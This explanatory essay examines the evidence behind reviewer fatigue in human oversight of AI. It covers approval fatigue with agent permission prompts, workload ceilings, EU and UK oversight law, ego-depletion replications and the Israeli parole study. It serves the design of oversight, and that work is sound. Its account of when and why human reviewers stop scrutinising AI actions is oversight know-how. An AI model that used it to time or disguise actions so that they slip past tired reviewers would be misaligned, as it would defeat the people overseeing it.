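# How solid is the evidence for reviewer fatigue in AI oversight design

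## What is claimed when AI reviewers are said to tire

Organisations that use AI systems usually have a person check what the system produces or proposes to do. Lawmakers, employers and AI companies all rely on this safeguard, commonly called "human in the loop". Reviewer fatigue is the idea that this person becomes less attentive and misses more errors as the work goes on. Advice to give AI reviewers breaks, short sessions and limited shifts is based largely on that idea.

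"Fatigue" covers several claims that psychologists have studied separately. Some are about effects over minutes, others about effects over whole nights, and one has little to do with being tired.

### What reviewers do

AI review means a person checking an AI system's output or proposed action before or after it takes effect. The newest form is approving an agent's actions one by one. An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it plan a step, carry it out with software tools, look at the result and repeat. Before certain steps, such as deleting a file or making a payment, the program stops to ask for permission. The person who answers is often the user, who requested the work and now also has to supervise it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) build much of their case in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* on this double role.

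Other reviewers work through a queue of finished outputs. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians changing from decision-makers into reviewers of this kind, who accept, reject or revise what an AI tool produces, such as a flag for possible lung cancer, a sepsis warning or a draft message to a patient.

Reading AI-written code is slower work. A programmer reviews a proposed change before it enters the product, and often a green mark beside it shows that the automatic tests have passed. Mitchell and colleagues report that some experienced developers take passing tests to mean that the code is correct.

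Data labelling differs from the other three because careless judgements end up in training data. Labellers rate or correct a model's outputs, and developers train later models on those ratings. Mitchell and colleagues fear a loop in which tired labellers approve fluent, confident answers without checking them carefully, and training then produces more such answers. They present this as a possibility and have no measurements of it.

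*Human in the loop needs attention in the loop*, a practitioner essay, opens at 16:30 with a reviewer on her fortieth AI-generated proposal of the day. It looks about as reasonable as the previous thirty-nine, and she clicks approve. If she started at nine and took an hour for lunch, she has had a little under ten minutes for each. A three-second approval and a careful one look the same in the compliance log. If the fortieth proposal contained a serious error, most people would say that she was tired, and they could mean at least five things by it.

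### Five claims under one word

**Ego depletion** is the claim that exerting self-control on one task leaves less of it for the next. On this account, it matters whether the reviewer had just used her self-control on something else, perhaps on keeping her temper in a meeting, and the number forty is irrelevant. If the claim is true, a short, effortful task will harm performance on an unrelated task straight afterwards.

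**Decision fatigue** is the claim that making many decisions in a row pushes later ones towards easier or default choices. It predicts the direction of the errors as well as their number. Late in a run of decisions, reviewers should approve too often if approving is the easy option and refuse too often if refusing is the default. Many readers have understood the well-known Israeli parole rulings as an example of excessive refusal.

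The **vigilance decrement** is a drop in the detection of rare targets as watching time increases. *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop* puts the first measurable loss within about fifteen minutes, or within five under a heavy workload. If those figures held for our reviewer, her detection would have started to slip before 09:30, and there would be no particular reason to single out 16:30.

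**Habituation** is a weaker response to a prompt or warning because the person has seen it many times, whether or not she is tired. A habituated reviewer would probably click through a familiar dialogue box even when well rested, but notice an unfamiliar one even when tired.

The fifth claim is about **long hours and lost sleep**. People who have been awake too long, are at the end of a long shift, or are working through the night react more slowly and have lapses of attention. Hours awake and time of day matter more here than the number of proposals reviewed.

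The remedies differ along with the time spans.

| Claim | What builds it up, and how fast | Remedy it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Ego depletion | Effortful self-control, over minutes | Rest after demanding tasks; keep review away from them |
| Decision fatigue | Consecutive decisions, over a session or a day | Fewer decisions per session; difficult cases early; no easy default |
| Vigilance decrement | Continuous watching, over minutes to an hour or so | Short watches, breaks, a change of task |
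| Habituation | Repeated exposure, over any number of days | Fewer prompts; prompts that look different when the stakes differ |
| Long hours and lost sleep | Hours awake and on duty, over a shift or several nights | Caps on hours; protected sleep between shifts |

A lunch break is a sensible remedy for the problem in the third row but nearly irrelevant to the one in the fourth. A twelve-hour cap on shifts does not prevent a decline that begins after fifteen minutes.

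Two other explanations for the missed error involve no tiredness. Automation complacency means checking a system poorly because it has usually been right. The low-prevalence effect means that people miss targets more often when they are rare, even at the start of a session. Writers on AI review often treat both as fatigue. AHRQ, for instance, warns that clinicians may grow less watchful if AI models rarely err, and calls this "an effect known as vigilance decrement". But the cause in that description is the system's good record, and a break won't stop a clinician from trusting the system too much.

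The common term "approval fatigue" adds to the confusion because it refers to approving an AI agent's requests without reading them, whether the cause is tiredness or habituation. Anthropic and Perplexity, two companies that sell agents, both named it as a core weakness when the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on agent security. Both attributed it to users getting used to the prompts, which is habituation, though Anthropic's own usage data show that experienced users interrupt agents more often even as they approve more automatically.

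### Who relies on these claims

Mitchell and colleagues make the fullest case for managing reviewers' time. They argue that overseeing AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Part of this is a loss of skill over months or years, which rest breaks would not restore. But they also cite the "physiological inevitability of fatigue" in proposing enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that share long or high-stakes work among several people.

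They give fatigue as the reason for breaks, rotation and shifts, but their references cover several different problems. They support breaks with a 2015 experiment by Helton and Russell on rest during a vigilance task. They support rotation with a 1996 study of how people monitor automation when tasks pass between person and machine, and a 2013 study of boredom among people supervising several unmanned vehicles. They support shifts with the US rules on duty and rest for airline crews. The case for breaks therefore depends on the vigilance decrement, the case for rotation mostly on complacency and boredom, and the case for shifts on long hours and lost sleep. None of these sources deals with AI review. One version of the proposed rotation, in which people alternate between doing a task with AI and without it, only makes sense if the problem is reliance on the machine.

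The support for approval fatigue itself is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite an Anthropic engineering post, a working paper on attacks against agents, a website whose author is unknown, and the unmanned-vehicle study again. They also address the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Part of their reply is a fair structural point. A search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, sometimes while a long plan is already running. The rest of the reply draws on a blog post, an anonymous Reddit thread, a doctor's newsletter and an EEG study of people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence makes the complaint credible, but it cannot show that review gets worse with time on task or that a break would help.

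They have a better argument for fixed schedules, which does not depend on those sources. Someone whose judgement is slipping may be the last to notice, and a scheduled break does not rely on her noticing.

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote the framework *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) for the federal industry department. It describes "oversight saturation", in which agents act faster than people can check them. According to the framework, decision fatigue "erodes scrutiny through repeated approval requests, until review becomes reflexive". By the definitions above, this sounds more like habituation, since the damage comes from the repetition of the requests.

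Their main control is a ceiling on workload. The organisation sets a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, by level of risk and period of time, and tracks measures such as approvals per hour, time spent on each item and the share of deliberately inserted errors that reviewers catch. When the load exceeds the ceiling, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Automatic rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions without a reviewer. Reid and colleagues give no number for the ceiling. Still, if the psychology of fatigue turns out to be weak, their proposal would suffer less than a break schedule would, because a reviewer with thirty seconds for a ten-minute job will miss things even when she is well rested.

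*Human in the loop needs attention in the loop* gives the most familiar advice, which is to protect breaks, keep review blocks short, and avoid piling the largest or riskiest changes onto the end of the day. It bases all three on the vigilance decrement and decision fatigue together, without saying how short a block should be. That gap matters because the first claim concerns minutes and the second a session or a day. The essay also recommends a trial in which, for one sprint (a work period common in software teams), the reviewer inspects the evidence and writes down a provisional judgement before opening the AI's recommendation. This guards against anchoring, the pull of the first answer a person sees, rather than fatigue, so it would be worth trying even with reviewers who never tired.

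### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which it defines by use. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026, does not require breaks or limit hours or workload. It requires the system's provider to make effective oversight possible. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. The article's only staffing figure applies to certain remote biometric identification systems. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

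The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use the system. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The article does not mention rest breaks, though "support" could be read to include them, and it expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. It also leaves their other duties under EU and national law in place, so ordinary rules on working time still apply to AI reviewers.

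In Britain the question arises through data protection law, which puts extra conditions on significant decisions about people that a machine makes without "meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, updated on 31 March 2026, lists five criteria for such involvement. The person should review the decision early enough for the review to matter, be able to influence the outcome, have the authority to change it, have suitable training, and take the relevant data into account. None of the criteria covers hours, breaks or caseload. Under the guidance, however, the criteria apply to every decision, and ad hoc spot checks are not enough. An organisation with overloaded reviewers therefore cannot check only a sample and still count the unchecked decisions as having meaningful human involvement.

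Of the official texts considered here, the ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit material, comes closest to a workload rule. In it, the regulator asks organisations to give reviewers "a manageable caseload" and enough resources to spend appropriate time on their tasks. The text gives no figure for either and does not mention breaks.

Other European regulators also treat the matter as one of organisation. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, asks in its checklist on human intervention for oversight in proportion to risk, backed by training and technical safeguards (EDPS, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper highlights the checklist's questions on escalation procedures, logs, performance indicators and operators' authority to suspend a system. The Dutch data protection authority published guidelines on meaningful human intervention in July 2025 (Digital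 Government, *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making*, 2025). In the consultation on them, the authority warned that time constraints and unclear interfaces can affect the outcome of decisions, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. Time pressure differs from time on task, however, because a reviewer can be rushed in her first five minutes.

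### The argument for a break, in four premises

If neither Article 14 nor the ICO supplies a number, anyone who prescribes a break or a session limit for AI reviewers has to justify it from evidence. When the justification is fatigue, it needs four premises:

1. Performance falls with time on task, meaning how long, or for how many items, a person has worked since the last break.
2. Tiredness is the cause.
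3. The practice restores performance.
4. The result carries over to AI review.

Testing the first premise takes more than counting misses, because a reviewer can miss more errors for two reasons. Her *sensitivity* may have dropped, so that she tells bad items from good ones less well. Or her *decision threshold* may have risen, so that she needs stronger suspicion to flag an item. To separate the two, researchers also count false alarms, the good items that she flags by mistake. Suppose that in the morning she flags 90 per cent of bad items and 20 per cent of good ones, and in the afternoon 68 per cent and 5 per cent. She misses over three times as many errors in the afternoon, but only her threshold has changed. The standard measure of sensitivity, d′, is about 2.1 both times. It is calculated as z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal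 curve. If her false alarms had stayed at 20 per cent while her hits fell to 68, d′ would have dropped to about 1.3, showing a loss of sensitivity. Clearer instructions or a reminder of the consequences of a miss may bring a raised threshold back down without rest.

The size of the fall matters too. *Effect size d* (a different measure from d′) is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If rested reviewers catch 80 planted errors out of 100 on average, tired ones catch 75, and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.5. Psychologists conventionally call that a medium effect.

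*Confounding* weakens the second premise. A confounder is another factor that changes with time on task and independently affects the result. If a queue puts the simple cases first, for example, accuracy will fall through the day even among people who never tire. Workplace records contain many such patterns because few workplaces assign cases in random order. An experimenter can randomise the order, but this makes the task more artificial.

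How far to trust a finding depends partly on when the researchers chose their analysis. *Preregistration* means publicly fixing the hypothesis and the analysis before seeing the data. A team that has preregistered a comparison of the first half hour with the last cannot later pick whichever two half hours happen to differ. A study that finds no effect may simply have had too few participants. A *Bayes factor* helps researchers interpret such a result. It is the number of times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of "breaks make no difference" means that the observed data are ten times more likely if breaks do nothing than if they help by the amount the researchers specified. Someone who began at even odds between these two hypotheses should now put the odds at ten to one that breaks do nothing.

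The third premise is partly independent of the second. If a randomized trial found that reviewers caught more errors when given breaks, an employer would have good reason to introduce breaks whatever the mechanism. Without such a trial, people infer the remedy from the supposed cause, so a mistake about the cause leads to the wrong remedy. For example, an employer who mistakes habituation for tiredness will pay for rest periods but leave the stream of identical prompts unchanged.

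As for the fourth premise, the settings can differ greatly. In a typical vigilance experiment, people watch a screen for a simple signal that appears rarely and at a pace they do not control. A programmer reading an AI-written change sets her own pace, can reread, and is looking for a mistake whose form she does not know in advance. Answering an agent's permission requests is not much like either task, since the requests interrupt other work and each takes a moment. A half-hour limit that suits the vigilance task may be pointless for code review, and for permission requests it is not obvious when the half hour would begin.

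## Ego depletion and its multi-laboratory tests

Ego depletion is the most surprising of the five claims because its proponents expect it after so little work. If they are right, a reviewer who spends five minutes keeping her temper with a colleague should then check AI proposals less well, even if she hasn't reviewed any yet that day.

### The two-task experiment

Roy Baumeister, Ellen Bratslavsky, Mark Muraven and Dianne Tice named the ego depletion effect in 1998. In their best-known experiment, students who had skipped a meal sat in front of fresh chocolate biscuits and a bowl of radishes. Some could eat the chocolate, while others had to eat radishes and leave the chocolate alone. The experimenters then timed how long both groups kept working on geometric puzzles that had no solution. The radish eaters gave up after about eight minutes on average, compared with about nineteen for the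 chocolate eaters.

The same paper included a duller task that later researchers reused many times. Participants cross out every "e" on a page until it becomes a habit. Some then get a new page with a more complicated rule, such as skipping any "e" near another vowel, so they have to keep overriding the habit.

Hundreds of experiments have used the same design. Researchers randomly assign participants to a first task that demands a lot of self-control or to an easier version of it. Everyone then does the same second task, which also requires self-control but seems unrelated. The depletion effect is worse performance on the second task by the group that had the harder first task. Random assignment prevents the confounding that affects workplace records.

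Baumeister, in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, traces the idea of ego depletion to about a year of reading about self-control. He read that people who tried to diet and quit smoking at the same time did badly at both, and that navy sonar operators could not keep watching for submarines indefinitely. (The sonar example is a case of the vigilance decrement, which has its own evidence.) He concluded that all forms of self-control draw on one limited supply of energy, so resisting chocolate could make someone worse at a puzzle afterward, and a tense meeting could make them worse at code review.

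Baumeister has since revised the theory. Depleted people performed well when experimenters offered them a good incentive, though they were more depleted afterwards. He therefore thinks people start to conserve energy well before they run out of it.

In 2010 Martin Hagger and three colleagues pooled 198 published tests of ego depletion, with 10,782 participants in total, and found an average effect size of d = 0.62. If scores in both groups follow normal curves of equal width, a randomly chosen depleted person would do worse than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. This probability is Φ(d/√2), where Φ converts a position on the standard normal curve into the proportion of the curve below it.

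### What publication bias does to an average

Hagger had some reason to doubt the effect from the start, because his own laboratory had trouble producing it, as he recalls in *Developing an open science ‘mindset’*. But many other laboratories had reported success, so he and his colleague Nikos Chatzisarantis decided to combine the results.

The meta-analysis combined only published tests, and journals are more likely to publish experiments that worked. The smaller the studies, the more this inflates the average effect. *No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences* (Lurquin, Michaelson and colleagues, 2016) reports that the average group in this literature had 27 people. The difference between two groups of that size has a standard error of about 0.27 standard deviations, so a result is statistically significant only when d reaches about 0.55.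 If ego depletion did not exist and journals published only significant results in the predicted direction, the published studies would still show an average d of about 0.66, slightly more than the meta-analysis found.

Luck alone cannot explain the literature, however. If there were no real effect, chance would produce a significant result in the predicted direction about once in forty attempts, so the 151 significant results among the 198 tests would imply some 6,000 experiments. But researchers can improve their odds without meaning to cheat, by stopping data collection once the result appears, dropping unusual participants afterwards, or measuring several outcomes and reporting the one that worked. Carter and McCullough (2014), in *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control*, cite a simulation in which the true effect was zero. Selective publication alone raised the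 average effect to 0.35, and adding these flexible practices raised it to 0.48.

Comparing small and large studies can reveal selective publication. Estimates from large studies fall close to the true effect, while those from small studies scatter widely on both sides of it. If small studies with weak results go unpublished, the remaining small studies will show bigger effects than the large ones. Carter and McCullough found this pattern in Hagger's data. They also found more significant results than studies of that size should produce. Even if the effect was as large as reported, only about 109 to 125 of the 198 tests should have reached significance.

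They then tried to correct the average in three ways. The first fits a line relating effect size to standard error across the studies, then uses it to estimate the effect in a hypothetical study with no error. This gave d = −0.10 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.23 to 0.02). A variant that uses the square of the standard error gave 0.25. The third, trim and fill, adds hypothetical missing studies until the scatter looks symmetrical. It added 73 and still gave about 0.50.

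Carter and McCullough preferred the lowest figure because simulations had suggested that the variant overestimates when the true effect is zero, and that trim and fill corrects too little. The procedure they followed had also done well on antidepressant trials, where the answer was known. Trials registered with the US drug regulator showed an average effect of 0.31. The published trials alone gave 0.41, which the procedure reduced to 0.29. But these methods become unreliable when studies differ a lot, as the depletion studies did.

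*A series of meta-analytic tests of the depletion effect* (Carter, Kofler and colleagues, 2015) repeated the meta-analysis with 116 studies, many of them unpublished. The uncorrected average effect fell to 0.43, and the corrected estimates ranged from −0.27, which would mean that using self-control improves it, to 0.24. According to *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task*, that analysis generally found no effect, except that people did somewhat worse on standardised tests after a depleting task.

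Cunningham and Baumeister (2016), in *How to Make Nothing Out of Something*, objected that Carter and colleagues had found 620 experiments and left most of them out. They also objected that ten graduate students had produced nearly two thirds of the unpublished results, and that nobody had graded the studies for quality. The objection about students is weak, since inexperience does not obviously bias results towards zero more than a wish to publish biases them upwards. Their better argument was that about three quarters of the unpublished effects pointed the way the theory predicts, when a true effect of zero should have split them roughly in half. That is some evidence for a small effect, though students who found nothing may also have been less likely to write up their work.

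The corrections disagree too much to show how large the effect is. They do show that nobody should plan around 0.62.

### Four tests across many laboratories

A better way to settle the matter is to collect new data under rules that prevent selective reporting. Many laboratories run the same procedure, fix the analysis in advance and publish the combined result whatever it is. Researchers have run four large tests of ego depletion this way.

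Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues published *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* in 2016. The Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Self-Control as Limited Resource* describes the tasks. Participants pressed a button whenever a word on the screen contained an "e", but the depletion group had to hold back if the "e" was near another vowel. Everyone then saw sets of three digits and pressed the key for the digit that differed. This is harder for 112 than for 121, because the 2 in 112 is in third place rather than second.

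Across 23 laboratories and 2,141 people, the effect was d = 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. At that effect size, a random depleted person would do worse than a random rested one about 51 per cent of the time, and only 54 per cent of the time at the top of the interval. *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise* (Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2016), a reply to critics, reports that all but one laboratory had predicted an effect. Three found one, and in one of those three it was the opposite of what the theory predicts.

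Junhua Dang, a psychologist who thought the 2016 procedure was too weak, led the next test with different tasks. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020) used the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, followed by the antisaccade task, in which they must look away from a flash on the screen. Twelve laboratories tested 1,775 people and found a small but statistically significant effect (d = 0.10). It rose to 0.16 when the researchers left out people who might have been answering at random. Even at 0.16, a randomly chosen depleted person has less than a 55 per cent chance of doing worse than a randomly chosen non-depleted person.

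Kathleen Vohs, a long-standing collaborator of Baumeister's, ran the largest test. After the 2016 result, she and Baumeister wrote that "this debacle shifts the burden of proof" onto believers in the effect (quoted in the blog post *Replication Crisis in Psychology*), and they promised a preregistered project of their own. For *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues asked depletion specialists to propose tasks, which the participating laboratories then rated. Analysts from outside the field ran the main analysis before Vohs saw any data.

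Each of the 36 laboratories chose one of two procedures. In the first, people crossed out every "e" for seven minutes to build the habit. They then worked for up to eight more minutes, following either the same rule or a harder one. The experimenters then measured how long people persisted with tracing puzzles, most of which had no solution. In the second procedure, people wrote for five minutes about a recent trip, and the depletion group had to avoid the letters A and N. Everyone then answered estimation questions, such as how many seeds a watermelon contains.

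The 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people. Exclusion rules fixed in advance removed 30 per cent of them, and the effect among the rest was d = 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. Only one laboratory found an effect whose interval excluded zero, about what chance would produce. The clearest sign of depletion was that depleted people gave up on the puzzles 27 seconds sooner, after about 16.5 minutes instead of 17. With nobody excluded, the effect was d = 0.08 and statistically significant.

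Vohs and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor comparing no effect with an effect of around 0.30, which they chose as roughly halfway between the 2010 and 2016 estimates. The data were 4.4 times more likely if there was no effect, but in the full sample they were about equally likely under both hypotheses. The comparison is much stronger evidence against a moderate effect than against a tiny one. If the true effect is 0.08, neither hypothesis describes it well.

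Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) made the first task much more demanding in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*. People did the antisaccade task for 30 to 40 minutes and then a Go/No-Go task, in which they had to respond quickly to most signals but not to certain others. In 14 samples, with 2,078 people tested in laboratories and online, the effect was between d = 0.31 and d = 0.35. The results varied little between samples, and the Bayes factor in favour of an effect was over 700.

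| Test | First task | Second task | Sample | Effect size d | Chance that a depleted person does worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues | Responding to the letter "e" by rule | Finding the odd digit | 23 labs, 2,141 people | 0.04 | 51% |
| *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* | Stroop | Antisaccade | 12 labs, 1,775 people | 0.10 | 53% |
| Vohs and colleagues | Crossing out "e" (15 minutes in all) or restricted writing (5 minutes) | Tracing puzzles or estimation questions | 36 labs, 3,531 people | 0.06; 0.08 without exclusions | 52% |
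| Dang and colleagues | Antisaccade (30 to 40 minutes) | Go/No-Go | 14 samples, 2,078 people | 0.31 to 0.35 | 59–60% |

The results of smaller tests with brief first tasks fit the upper three rows. Lurquin and colleagues preregistered an experiment with 200 people, half of whom had to ignore words that appeared on the screen during a six-minute video. The two groups did equally well on a memory task afterwards. *Failure to Replicate Depletion of Self-Control* reports no effect in any of four studies that used popular depletion tasks. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* also found no effect in data from Many Labs 3, another project across several laboratories.

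### Did the failed tests deplete anyone?

Baumeister's main defence is that most failed replications never depleted their participants. If so, they didn't test whether depletion impairs performance. He argues that researchers wanted short, computerised tasks that any laboratory could run, and that such tasks are too mild. He sees very few cases in which people were truly depleted and then performed normally.

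Defenders of ego depletion can cite a reanalysis of the 2016 test, Dang's (2016) commentary *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, which has the same title as the study. Dang found that the depletion group felt hardly more fatigued than the comparison group (d = 0.07). The procedure had also dropped the phase in which people build up the habit of responding to every "e", so they had less to override. In the depletion group, people who said the first task took more effort did worse on the second task, but the comparison group showed no such pattern.

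That is a reasonable criticism of the 2016 procedure, but it does not make the result a success, though Baumeister says the replication "had actually sort of worked". Dang tried four ratings (effort, difficulty, frustration and fatigue), and only effort showed the pattern. Although people were randomly assigned to the two tasks, their effort ratings could reflect differences that existed beforehand. Someone who struggles with a fiddly computer task may well struggle with the next one too, without having used up any self-control. Hagger and Chatzisarantis add that the task lasted about as long as those in many earlier experiments that had found the effect. If it was too mild to deplete anyone, those earlier results need another explanation.

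The defence is much weaker against Vohs and colleagues, who restored the habit-building phase, used paper and pen, and took their tasks from a list that specialists had drawn up. Their depletion groups reported more effort, frustration and fatigue than the comparison groups. The difference in fatigue was modest (d = 0.25), but the writing task produced a very large difference in reported effort (d = 3.09). Almost everyone who had to avoid the letters A and N found the writing harder than those who could write freely. The effect on the estimation questions that followed was close to zero (d = 0.01).

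Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that the estimation questions are a poor test of depletion. The scoring rewards typical answers, whether or not they are right, and a person who irons shirts every week has an advantage on the question of how long ironing takes, however tired she is. These are good reasons to set that half of the study aside, but the other half still gives only d = 0.12 for the tracing puzzles, or about a 53 per cent chance that a depleted person does worse than someone in the comparison group. Englert and Bertrams object to this half too, because crossing out letters for 15 minutes is boring and coping with boredom takes self-control, so the comparison group may also have been depleted. But if an easy, dull task depletes people about as much as a demanding one, it is hard to say what result would count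 against the theory.

In an exploratory analysis, Vohs and colleagues found a larger depletion effect among people who reported more fatigue, which offers Baumeister some support. However, participants rated their fatigue after the second task, so some may well have said they were tired because they had just given up on a puzzle.

Baumeister also blames the use of computers, writing that multi-laboratory tests in social psychology tend to fail when a computer administers the tasks and to succeed when people interact in person. The ego depletion results show the opposite pattern. Vohs and colleagues used experimenters and paper and found almost no effect, while the clear success of 2025 came from reaction tasks that some participants did online.

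His complaint about how journals treat positive results is partly fair, since fashion can bias editors and reviewers against a theory as well as for it. But when he says that an editor had a positive result buried in a supplementary file, he appears to mean the study by Vohs and colleagues, which reports the full-sample effect of 0.08 in its abstract. They presented that effect as secondary because they had not planned the analysis in advance, which is how preregistration should work.

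Finally, Baumeister argues that chance would have produced results in both directions, whereas hundreds of published results favour the theory and almost none go the other way. He is right about chance, but a researcher who expects depletion and finds improvement is likely to suspect a mistake and not publish the study. Counting published results therefore cannot answer a criticism about which studies get published. The unpublished studies that Cunningham and Baumeister counted are better evidence, but they suggest a small effect at most.

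### Is the 2025 result ego depletion?

Baumeister believes that the 2025 test should settle the question. He says the effect is real, and medium or large when researchers do the experiment properly. He also expects it to be stronger in daily life than in a laboratory, and gives the example of an officer who has slept for two hours and has already sent soldiers to their deaths. That officer is short of sleep and under extreme stress, so the example could support several theories of fatigue.

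Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who once worked on ego depletion and became one of its main critics, accepts the new result but rejects Baumeister's interpretation of it. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, he argues that Dang and colleagues have produced ordinary mental fatigue, which psychologists have studied for over a century. Ego depletion, by contrast, was supposed to involve a special resource that a few minutes of self-control could drain. He estimates that depletion tasks usually last five to ten minutes. Over 1,000 studies have now tested the effect, and he thinks a result that needed tasks of 30 to 40 minutes doesn't support the many that used brief ones, so researchers would have to test each of those studies' claims again.

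Inzlicht is not a neutral judge, because he helped develop a rival theory and discloses that he has written a methods paper with Dang. He also overstates the negative evidence when he writes that two large replications found nothing, since he omits Dang's 2020 test, which found a small effect. He says that fatigue usually takes hours to appear, so an effect after half an hour is earlier than his own account implies.

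He is right on the main point, though, and the size of the older studies helps to show why. Inzlicht estimates that a study needs about 320 participants to have a good chance of detecting the 2025 effect. The older studies had about 54, in two groups of 27. If every one of them had used a long, demanding task and the true effect had been 0.33, only about one in five would have found a significant result. That would be around 40 of the 198 tests in the 2010 meta-analysis, but 151 were significant. Even a real effect of the size that Dang and colleagues found cannot explain so many significant results, which Baumeister wants it to confirm.

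The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Hagger and Chatzisarantis wrote in 2016 that they believed ego depletion was real and similar to cognitive fatigue, but that short tasks were a poor way to produce it. Baumeister now calls it "a kind of fatigue." Both he and Inzlicht cite doctors who prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics as the day goes on. The remaining disagreement is partly about what to call the effect and partly about what causes it.

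Baumeister thinks that tired people conserve a limited supply of energy. Inzlicht favours a motivational account, in which they can still make an effort but are less willing to. The theories are hard to tell apart because, under both, a tired person can do well if the reward is large enough. Baumeister also predicts that the person will then do worse on later tasks. Vohs and colleagues compared the theories by asking participants how motivated they had felt during the second task, and the depleted and control groups gave nearly the same answers. This is only weak evidence against the motivational account, because the groups also performed nearly the same, which left hardly any drop in performance to explain.

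The difference would matter to an employer. If tired reviewers are unwilling to try, higher stakes or more interesting work might restore their performance without a rest. If they are conserving a limited supply of energy, the same measures would work for a while but leave them worse off later. The 2025 result is consistent with both explanations.

That result also doesn't prove that length made the difference. The 2025 test used a longer first task than the earlier ones, but it also used a different combination of tasks. It used the antisaccade task to cause depletion, whereas in 2020 that task had measured it. A direct test would give some people five minutes of a task and others forty, then compare both groups on the same measure. Until someone does this on a large scale, length remains the most likely explanation. Hagger and Chatzisarantis note that longer tasks went with larger effects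 in the 2010 meta-analysis too, though publication bias affects that comparison as well.

### From a button press to a judgement about AI output

Approving an agent's requests is the kind of AI review most like a Go/No-Go task. Most requests are harmless, so the reviewer gets used to clicking "approve" and must stop herself when a dangerous one appears. After half an hour of demanding work, she might click before she has understood the request. The 2025 result makes such slips somewhat more plausible but does not show that they happen, because a Go/No-Go task requires a response within about a second, while an approval dialogue has no time limit.

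Most errors in AI review differ from those in a Go/No-Go task, where the signal itself tells people what to do and they fail because they respond too fast. A clinician who accepts a wrong draft message, or a programmer who accepts a faulty change, has usually not noticed that anything is wrong. Noticing requires knowing what the patient's record says or what the code is meant to do, and making the effort to compare. Fatigue might well reduce that effort, but a button-pressing task does not measure it. Standardised tests, the one outcome on which Carter and colleagues found an effect, are closer to this sort of work. That makes them a good candidate for the next large preregistered study, though a single positive result among several kinds of outcome is weak evidence.

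An effect of d = 0.33 is a difference of a third of a standard deviation, not a third more errors. Suppose again that rested reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If the 2025 effect carried over in full, depleted reviewers would catch between 76 and 77 on average. At d = 0.06, the figure for brief tasks, they would catch 79.4. Missing three or four more errors per 100 could matter a great deal in a hospital, but nobody could detect the difference by watching one reviewer for a week. In about four comparisons out of ten, the depleted reviewer would catch more errors than the rested one.

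Go/No-Go scores are also hard to interpret, because people who speed up will press more often when they should have held back. That would reflect a change in decision threshold rather than sensitivity. If the same happens to someone approving an agent's requests, a simple remedy such as a short delay before the button becomes active might work as well as a rest.

The evidence does not support scheduling a break between a short, trying task and a review session, so a reviewer who has just spent five minutes keeping her temper can start work. A break after half an hour or more of intense concentration on something else is sensible but still a guess, because the 2025 experiment moved people from one task to the next and did not test whether a break would help.

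## The Israeli parole rulings and their reanalyses

Laboratory tests of ego depletion find small effects, mostly among volunteers with nothing at stake. The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from real parole decisions, where the effect looked very large.

### Fifty days of parole hearings

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli judges made on 50 days over ten months. Each judge sat on a parole board with a criminologist and a social worker, who gave advice. The two boards studied handled about 40 per cent of the country's parole requests. Most of the rulings were on parole, and the rest were on other requests, such as to remove a tracking device or move to another prison. A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each.

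The judge chose when to take two meal breaks, a late-morning snack and lunch, which split the day into three sessions. The share of rulings that favoured the prisoner fell from about 65 per cent at the start of each session to nearly zero by the end.

Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions had worn the judges down, so they defaulted to leaving the prisoner where he was. Refusing did seem easier, since favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2, and the written verdicts ran to about 90 and 47 words respectively. When the researchers analysed the number of cases heard and the minutes elapsed together, only the number of cases predicted the ruling. That fits decision fatigue better than simple tiredness, but the two measures rose together too closely for the analysis to separate them well.

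Nearly half of the "unfavourable" rulings were postponements, typically for about a month. The researchers counted them as refusals because the prisoner stayed in prison in the meantime. But a judge who puts off a difficult case just before lunch may be short of time rather than tired.

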